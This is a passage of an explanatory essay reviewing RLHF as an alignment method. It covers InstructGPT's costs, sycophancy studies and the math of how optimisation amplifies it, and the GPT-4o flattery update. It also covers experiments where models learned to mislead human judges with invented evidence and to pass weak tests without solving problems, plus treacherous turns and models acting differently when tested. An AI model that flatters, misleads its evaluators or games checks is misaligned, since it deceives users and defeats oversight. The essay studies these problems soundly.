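The method also took little computation and human work. RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model took 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3, and the total is still below 2% when supervised training of a model of the same size is included. OpenAI estimates that the human work took about 20,000 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work for each of 40 contractors.

Leike writes that the resulting gain in preference scores was equivalent to making the model more than 100 times larger, and that he would have been amazed by a gain equivalent to making it five times larger. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

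The percentages slightly understate what RLHF requires, since it needed so little compute only because GPT-3 had already been trained. OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that the model already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. Still, a developer who already has a large model needs only the extra 2% of compute.

Defenders of ratings also care about the "alignment tax", the money or performance a developer gives up to make a model aligned, because a high tax gives competing developers a reason to skip alignment. InstructGPT's tax was low because a training term that preserved its skill at predicting ordinary text recovered most of the performance it had lost to RLHF on standard tests.

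There was some evidence that people don't have to supply ratings for every kind of task, which would be expensive. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but when the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French. GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code, which was rare in its training data. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when addressed in another language.

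### From "preferred" to "aligned"

Ouyang and colleagues claim only that they aligned a model to one group of people. The claim that a model is aligned *because* people prefer it is much stronger. None of these defenders states it outright, but some come close to assuming it in their conclusions.

OpenAI warns in its announcement that its procedure doesn't guarantee alignment with any group broader than the people who shaped the data, but concludes that the techniques significantly improve "the alignment of general-purpose AI systems with human intentions". Ouyang and colleagues write of the modest cost of "increasing model alignment", which they measure mainly by what raters preferred. Leike moves from ratings to alignment most plainly, inferring from the hundredfold gain in preference scores that a moderate amount of fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour much more aligned.

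These are claims about improvement, which are easier to defend than the claim that InstructGPT was aligned. OpenAI itself called the model "quite far from fully aligned". But even a claim about improvement requires preference scores to rise and fall with the qualities that are supposed to make up alignment. They mostly did when InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3, but raters also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, which made things up less often. A higher preference score is therefore evidence that a model is more aligned, but developers need to check it against separate tests of each criterion.

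### A base for harder supervision

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 as a first step. He rejects the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment. Since 2015, he had thought the simplest plausible strategy was for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the model to produce actions that scored well. He contrasts this with trying to write down human values as a formal function.

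Christiano also expected simple versions of this approach to run into problems, possibly fatal ones. The consequences of a model's actions are hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well throughout training and then do something harmful too quickly for anyone to stop it, which researchers call a treacherous turn. He wanted to work on fixing these problems, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. Someone had to show that the basic version worked before a more elaborate one could get much attention.

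The remedies he and Leike had in mind use AI systems to help people judge. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. In iterated amplification, a person solves a hard problem by giving parts of it to AI assistants, and the developers train a new model on the result. OpenAI's main approach in 2022 was recursive reward modelling, in which developers train one model to help people evaluate another. They assume the helper's work is easier to check than the original task. If it is still too hard to check, they train another model to help people check it.

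A rater who hasn't read a novel, for example, can't tell whether a summary of it is any good, and reading the novel takes days. OpenAI trained a model to summarise the individual chapters, so that raters could check the book summary against the chapter summaries. Another model wrote criticisms of summaries, which helped people find 50% more flaws. Leike found this encouraging, though he suggested that the raters may simply not have been very careful without the model's help. All these methods need a way to turn scarce human judgement into a training signal, which RLHF provides.

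Leike and his co-authors wrote that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation" because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what the model does. They did not expect RLHF alone to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike used the phrase "RLHF YOLO" for the plan of collecting a lot of ratings on tasks people can judge and hoping the model behaves on the rest.

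AI assistance has limits as well. Leike describes a hypothetical model that predicts the effects of drugs very accurately but can't explain its predictions. Even with an equally capable assistant, people would need trials to tell whether a drug the model proposed was safe, and trials would miss side effects that took many years to appear. He concedes that recursive reward modelling would not work well in this case. OpenAI adds that relying on an assistant to judge could amplify the assistant's own biases.

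### Alignment or a better product?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to the word "alignment". On this view, a company asked people which outputs they liked, trained its model to produce more of them, and sold the result. That is a form of customer research, which firms have long done without calling it alignment.

Ouyang and colleagues anticipate the objection in a footnote. They say that developers commonly fine-tune models on human data before release to get good performance on a company's particular use, whereas their own aim was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. This reply is weak because the same training on the same data produces the same model, whatever the developers intended.

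A better reply is that training can unlock abilities a model already has. Teaching a model to do long division makes it more capable. But GPT-3 could already write a story about a frog, even though it produced ideas for other stories when asked for one. Training that fixes this leaves the model's abilities much the same and changes whether it uses them for what the user wants, which can reasonably be called alignment. Leike calls the gap between what GPT-3 could do for people and what it did by default an "alignment overhang". This distinction between adding abilities and unlocking them fits instruction-following well, but it fits a more pleasant tone or a tidier layout less well, since raters may reward these in a model that already does what the user asked.

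The commercial effect of RLHF became a separate dispute after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and therefore responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. If he was right, alignment researchers' work on RLHF had sped up the development they were worried about.

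Christiano thought the chat format, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become mattered much more. He expected training on well-written dialogues would have had nearly the same effect. As evidence, he cited the modest differences between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, only the second of which used reinforcement learning. But another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained the first to imitate model outputs that people had rated highly. Both models therefore learned from human ratings, so comparing them gives little evidence of how much the ratings contributed.

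Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test. He called it "economically unviable" and blamed the lack of RLHF, though he was relying on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. He and Christiano ended up closer on the size of the effect. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion once Habryka explained that he meant 2 to 5% of all AI investment. Christiano also estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

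Sydney also shows why measuring sales can't settle the original objection. Its hostile replies made it a bad product, and people on the same forum cited them as a striking case of misalignment. Where users know what they want and can tell whether they have got it, a better-aligned assistant will usually be a better product too. Alignment and product quality differ when what a customer or user wants is bad for other people. In those cases, ratings support a claim about alignment only if raters are instructed to look beyond the customer's satisfaction, and InstructGPT's raters were instructed to prioritize this only in the final evaluation.

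### What optimists measured by 2026

Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and his case for optimism no longer rests on raters' preferences. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he calls automated auditing the best overall measure available, though very imperfect. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and Leike reports that OpenAI's and Google's also improved.

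The argument has the same structure as in 2022. Researchers choose a flawed measure, change the training, and see whether the score improves. In Anthropic's tests, models acting as agents sometimes turned against the people they worked for. Leike says fairly simple additions to the training data reduced this misbehaviour to essentially zero. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could inflate the scores. Leike thinks this accounts for little of the improvement at Anthropic but doesn't vouch for other companies' models.

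Other recent assessments are similarly mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, still judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned".

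RLHF was meant to lead to supervision of harder tasks, but progress on that has been slower. Leike writes that alignment research is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. His team spent much of 2025 working on ways to supervise tasks that are both difficult and fuzzy, where nobody can simply check the answer, and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels don't benefit from careful reasoning, so a method that helps people reason about them helps little.

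## The objection that raters reward what convinces them

A rater can reward only what seems true, helpful or safe. If a false answer seems true, the rater rewards it, and training makes answers like it more common. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object by having people judge flat images of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because raters couldn't tell this from reaching for it.

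The objection makes two claims. The first is that raters make mistakes in predictable directions, so a model can score well by producing outputs that raters misjudge. The second is that ratings would fall short even if raters made no mistakes, because people rate outputs, and the same output can come from different motives. Experiments provide direct evidence about the first claim, while the second rests more on argument. Most remedies for rater error don't address the second claim.

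Casper and colleagues think better management can reduce the mistakes raters make when they are rushed or bored. They also think that people judge difficult work badly and can be misled, and they call these problems "fundamental", meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. They cite a study in which raters missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

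### Mistakes that lean in one direction

If raters sometimes pick the wrong reply at random, the reward model's scores move closer together but usually stay in the same order. Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of reply do more damage, because the reward model learns them as though they were preferences.

Confident wording causes mistakes of this kind. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in replies from five language models. Some replies came from models with a hidden instruction to answer authoritatively, and others from models told to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

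| Style of reply | Factual errors reported by raters | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the assertive replies than in any other style, while the raters found the fewest there, despite having instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only 300 replies across five styles, and they acknowledge that their own judgements weren't strictly unbiased. But the two error counts for assertive replies differ more than tenfold, which a few doubtful cases are unlikely to explain.

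Raters also let their general impression of a reply affect their answers to specific questions about it. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them a reply that a model had written to a different prompt. Raters marked these replies as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a reply's facts less accurate.

A separate group of raters gave the replies an overall score. Refusing a request lowered this score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or better replies seemed more assertive.

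### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also favour replies that agree with the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five then-current assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

All five gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. They also backed down when mildly challenged. When told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although each could name the right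 poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether ratings encouraged this, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the raters' choices from those features. On comparisons not used to fit it, the model was 71.3% accurate, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

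The team then wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the agreeing replies were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections didn't say why the user was wrong. Corrections that did usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

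Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred corrections that came with explanations overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions and had no reason to feel flattered, so at least part of the problem is that they couldn't tell which reply was true.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A six-point lean in raters' choices may not sound serious. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes it worse. They begin with the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with its normalising constant $Z(x)$ written out:

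$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, as before. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for its inverse, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation.)

Now let $g(x,y)$ equal 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ is then the share of replies that endorse the belief. After training, this share is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the share before training gives

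$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{opt}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z(x)} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive when endorsing replies tend to have larger exponentiated rewards than other replies. Training therefore increases endorsement exactly when endorsing replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring replies. The derivation isn't specific to sycophancy, so $g$ could equally mark replies that are long, assertive or correct.

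Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, endorsing it earns one extra unit of reward, and β = 1. Replies that endorse the belief get a weight of $e \approx 2.72$ and the others a weight of 1. The normalising constant is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 ≈ 1.52, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 ≈ 0.36. Dividing the covariance by the constant gives a rise of about 24 percentage points, so the trained model endorses the belief about 54% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would endorse the belief more than 99.9% of the time.

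The factor in the covariance, which is 0.3 × 0.7 in the example, is largest when the starting model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of reply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification. This holds under light optimisation but fails when the reward gap is large relative to β. In the example, a model that endorses the belief only 1% of the time would reach about 3% with β = 1, but 99.6% with β = 0.1. These figures describe the optimum, so they show the direction and potential size of the effect but don't predict what a particular model will do.

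Average scores don't always determine which responses training makes more common. Suppose corrections always score 1, while endorsements score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time. Corrections have the higher average score, so training with a heavy KL penalty makes them more common. At β = 1, however, the average weight is 2.7 for corrections and nearly 16 for endorsements, because $e^5$ is about 148. Training then makes endorsements more common because a few are very persuasive. A developer who checked only average rewards would miss this effect.

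### Where the reward gap comes from

When optimisation is light, the change in $g$ is approximately $\text{Cov}_{\text{start}}(g, r)/\beta$, which is positive if endorsing replies have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward to comparisons between a reply that endorses the false belief and one that corrects it. They average the log-odds that raters choose the endorsement over these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the reward favours endorsement exactly when this average is positive.

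It isn't enough for most raters to prefer the endorsement on most pairs. If raters choose it 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. Developers therefore have a reason to include some endorsements that raters will recognise as badly wrong.

Balancing a dataset politically wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement. If raters favour answers that match what the user seems to believe, they reward agreement with users on both sides of an argument, and the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in general.

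Shapira and colleagues conjecture that some raters choose replies that agree with the user because those replies seem supportive, while other raters choose them because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies. Anthropic's first assistant learned from raters who did both, while InstructGPT's raters mostly judged replies to prompts written by customers, but the two projects differed in too many other ways for a comparison to test this.

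They did test the main prediction. For each question with a user's mistaken suggestion, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies to each prompt from a separate model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the rest.

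So the same reward model can make a language model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results in 2023. Choosing replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against it made the model give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause. But Claude 2's reward model did not train that sycophancy away, as one that strongly penalised it should have.

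### Wrong answers that people approve

Neither of these studies shows that training made people worse at judging a model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person judges it, and the reward used in training, which imitates that judgement. Ordinary RLHF might raise the reward and people's ratings without making the answers more correct.

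In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming task used a set of difficult coding problems, for which there were too few human judgements to fit a reward model. The team instead imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

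Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced the work. Training barely improved the correctness of the model's work in any of the three set-ups.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
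|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In one of the reading set-ups, people were wrong more often than right after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for false answers and invented more believable evidence. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so people were more likely to rely on running a few tests, and the faulty programs often passed them all.

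The time limit probably made the reading results worse. A passage of that length takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three. The programming results also don't come from a reward model fitted to human ratings, although the two-test reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with one another. The models had about seven billion parameters each, which is small by later standards. Still, the raters had relevant skills, the researchers paid them to be right, and optimisation made them less accurate.

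### What newer measurements add

The models in the studies by Sharma, Wen and Hosking are now several generations old. More recent work on open models gives a better idea of where sycophancy comes from. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of models from five families at every available stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to release.

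They separate two behaviours with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had gone through further training. This fits the view that developers train it into models. It doesn't show that raters' preferences are responsible, because further training also includes imitating written answers, from which a model can also learn to apologise and back down.

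In these conversations, when the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. This is some evidence against relying on a model's knowledge to limit sycophancy.

Part of the uncertainty comes from how researchers measure the behaviour. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) find five main ways of measuring it in the literature and complain that current research doesn't test whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user, or it may be treating the objection as evidence, which is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues accept that how far a model should defer is a "nuanced question". Their results are easiest to interpret where the first answer was right and the user gave no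 reason for doubting it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the problem in two posts, the longer of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

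The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

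The covariance result makes this explanation plausible. Under light optimisation, the covariances of separate rewards add up. If the main reward scores flattery slightly below honest criticism and the new one scores it well above, the total can favour flattery even though most of the training signal hasn't changed. OpenAI hasn't published the weights or scores needed to check whether this happened.

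OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

Casper and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier. Developers often judge a reward model by training a language model on it and asking people whether they like the result. Since the reward model also learned from people's approval, an error in training is likely to recur in the test. The expert testers were useful because they looked for something other than whether users were pleased.

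OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and then restored an earlier version of the model. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try updates early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when its metrics are good. These changes make OpenAI more likely to catch a sycophantic model before release, but they don't by themselves stop thumbs-up data from rewarding flattery. Even if users judged replies correctly, there would still be the broader question of how far developers should trust momentary approval.

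### Better raters

One reply is that developers should use more careful raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest a trained and well-paid group, or several raters per item with careful aggregation. Aggregation works when raters make independent mistakes and are usually right. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of spotting the true response, a majority vote finds it 84% of the time. But if a persuasive falsehood lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the results worse on questions where most people are fooled.

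Experts should be harder to fool, and a doctor will notice medical errors that a crowdworker can't. But expertise has to match the task, and experts are expensive. Casper and colleagues regard the trade-off between cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, since a fixed budget buys either many quick judgements or fewer careful ones. Wen and colleagues also used readers and programmers who were more skilled than a typical crowd, and dismissed those who did badly in a training round.

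AI assistance, such as the model-written critiques of summaries that OpenAI tried, might help experts review more outputs. But according to Wen and colleagues, most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on errors that a model has learned to make convincing. Assistance that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help them find these.

Another proposal, from Cheng (2026) in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, is that developers should learn what people reject instead of what they prefer. Cheng argues that "better" depends on many shifting considerations, which are easily mixed up with agreement with the user, while a factual error is an error in any context. The paper presents no new experiments, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may still need positive preferences. The proposal also has a practical problem, because a clearer question doesn't help raters who can't recognize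 the errors. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters directly whether each reply was factually wrong, the raters missed most of the errors in assertive replies.

### Rewards that a program can check

If a task has a correct answer, developers can reward correctness directly instead of relying on human impressions. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for true correctness. The models became more accurate, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose far less than it had when the reward imitated human judgement. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

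In the reading task, the model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, not for explaining it. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many readers said they were unsure. That model would be little help to someone who needs to understand an answer or decide whether to trust it.

An automatic check can also be too weak. The original programming reward was a program that ran two easy tests, and the language model learned to pass them without solving the problem. The full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit. Replacing a human judgement with an automatic check helps only if the check covers what the developer cares about. Nobody has such a check for the subjective tasks that led developers to use ratings.

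### Corrections to the reward

Developers can instead keep the ratings and adjust the reward. Sharma and colleagues tried a simple version by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of every conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The replies this modified reward model chose were less sycophantic, but not as truthful as those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge picked the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic, and about 25% of its picks were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% of the ordinary reward model's picks. Better scoring could therefore have removed much of the sycophancy, but sometimes the language model hadn't produced a truthful reply to choose.

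Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses it:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's endorsing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over its other replies. In the earlier example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e$ and β is 1, so the penalty is 1. This exactly cancels the extra unit of reward, so the trained model endorses the belief 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Among all policies that don't endorse the belief more often than the starting model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy.

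The guarantee only stops endorsement from rising above the starting rate, so a model that starts out sycophantic stays sycophantic. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that holds average endorsement steady across prompts but allows it to rise on some if it falls on others. They haven't tested either penalty in training, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

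The correction also requires detecting which prompts contain false beliefs and which replies endorse them. A user may express a belief only through the framing of a question, and a reply may endorse it by leaving out the other side. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make mistakes, which optimisation could exploit. Replacing the problem of an imperfect reward model with the smaller problem of an imperfect detector may be worthwhile, but only for a bias someone has already identified.

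Before correcting a reward model, developers also need to know whether it or the raters made the mistake. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's comparisons and found that it contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone made the mismatch worse, which suggests the reward model was sensitive to style. But a language model that labelled the same pairs independently often disagreed with the raters too. Where the reward model had contradicted the raters both before and after training on the data, the language model agreed with them only 34% of the time. The raters may have been wrong in many of these cases, or the two models may share a bias. The study can't determine which, because it treats human choices as correct.

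### What perfect ratings would leave out

Casper and colleagues argue that even if every rating were correct, a trained model could still pursue the wrong goal in use, because training can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training example.

One model could aim to summarise contracts accurately and another to have its summaries approved. If raters checked every clause, both would write accurate summaries and earn identical scores. They would differ only when a client signed a contract after reading just the summary. Casper and colleagues mention a more extreme scenario from earlier work, in which a system trained with RLHF comes to seek control of the process that assigns rewards.

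This argument about motives applies to any method that trains a model only on its outputs. For example, a program that passes every test earns the same reward whatever led the model to write it. Casper and colleagues note that many of the problems they list aren't unique to RLHF. The argument is therefore a weak reason to replace human ratings with some other score. It is a stronger objection to using ratings as a *definition* of alignment, because two models could match raters' preferences equally well while only one would behave acceptably when nobody was checking.

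Some of RLHF's developers, including Christiano, had already accepted this objection and defended ratings as a base for further work. Casper and colleagues don't reject that use, and they recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances. The two sides differ mainly over how much reassurance to take from a good preference score in the meantime.

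A defender could also reply that motives matter only when they affect behaviour, so developers should test behaviour in more situations. This would expose the approval-seeking model if a test included a contract that the model had reason to think nobody would read. But developers can test only a limited number of situations, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

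Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations that put social pressure on a model. The replies looked so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time. But the model's internal activity separated the three types perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. This supports the claim that a model can arrive at similar outputs in different ways. It doesn't show that the differences are motives, since the researchers chose the three categories in advance.

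Methods that read a model's internal activity can also fail on the cases that matter most. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, on programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code after a trigger phrase. Earlier work had reported near-perfect detection for such a model, and the probe worked well there. But it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model, where nobody had planted the misleading errors.

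## The objection that one score hides disagreement

Even raters who check every fact and make no mistakes may choose different replies, because they want different things. RLHF has to turn their choices into one score per reply, and critics object that it settles the disagreement by a rule that developers never deliberately chose.

A comparison doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one reply to another. Suppose 60% of raters value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.8, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal). The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B's average value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88, and A's is only 0.60. But each rater reports only which reply they prefer, so A wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under a light KL penalty, training can make the language model give A almost every time.

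More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because a million of them would still split 60 to 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the problem, makes a similar point about even splits. With one comparison per person, nobody can tell an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing views.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

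Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns in these situations. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that, under certain conditions, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by how often it beats each of the other candidates, averaged over all of them.

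The proof is short. Training adjusts the score $r(y)$ of each reply until the loss stops falling. At that point, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for the reply equals its actual average win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

Here $y'$ is a randomly drawn competing reply. The left side rises whenever $r(y)$ rises, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Because only the averages have to match, the model can be badly wrong about a particular pair if its errors on other pairs offset that error.

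The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that every pair is equally likely to come up. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version in which some replies appear more often than others, provided the two replies in each pair are drawn independently from the same source. Real reward models have limited data, and changing one score also changes others, so they follow Borda count only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on artificial data in which raters disagreed sharply about some options. The learned scores stayed close to the Borda count and differed from the average value.

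Critics illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company that runs it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

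This happens because Borda count is equivalent to converting the value each person puts on a reply into its percentile among all the candidate replies, then averaging the percentiles across people. If a person finds most replies middling, a very good reply and a life-changing one are only a few percentiles apart, so strong preferences count for less than they would in an average of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad. It hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views, and they warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

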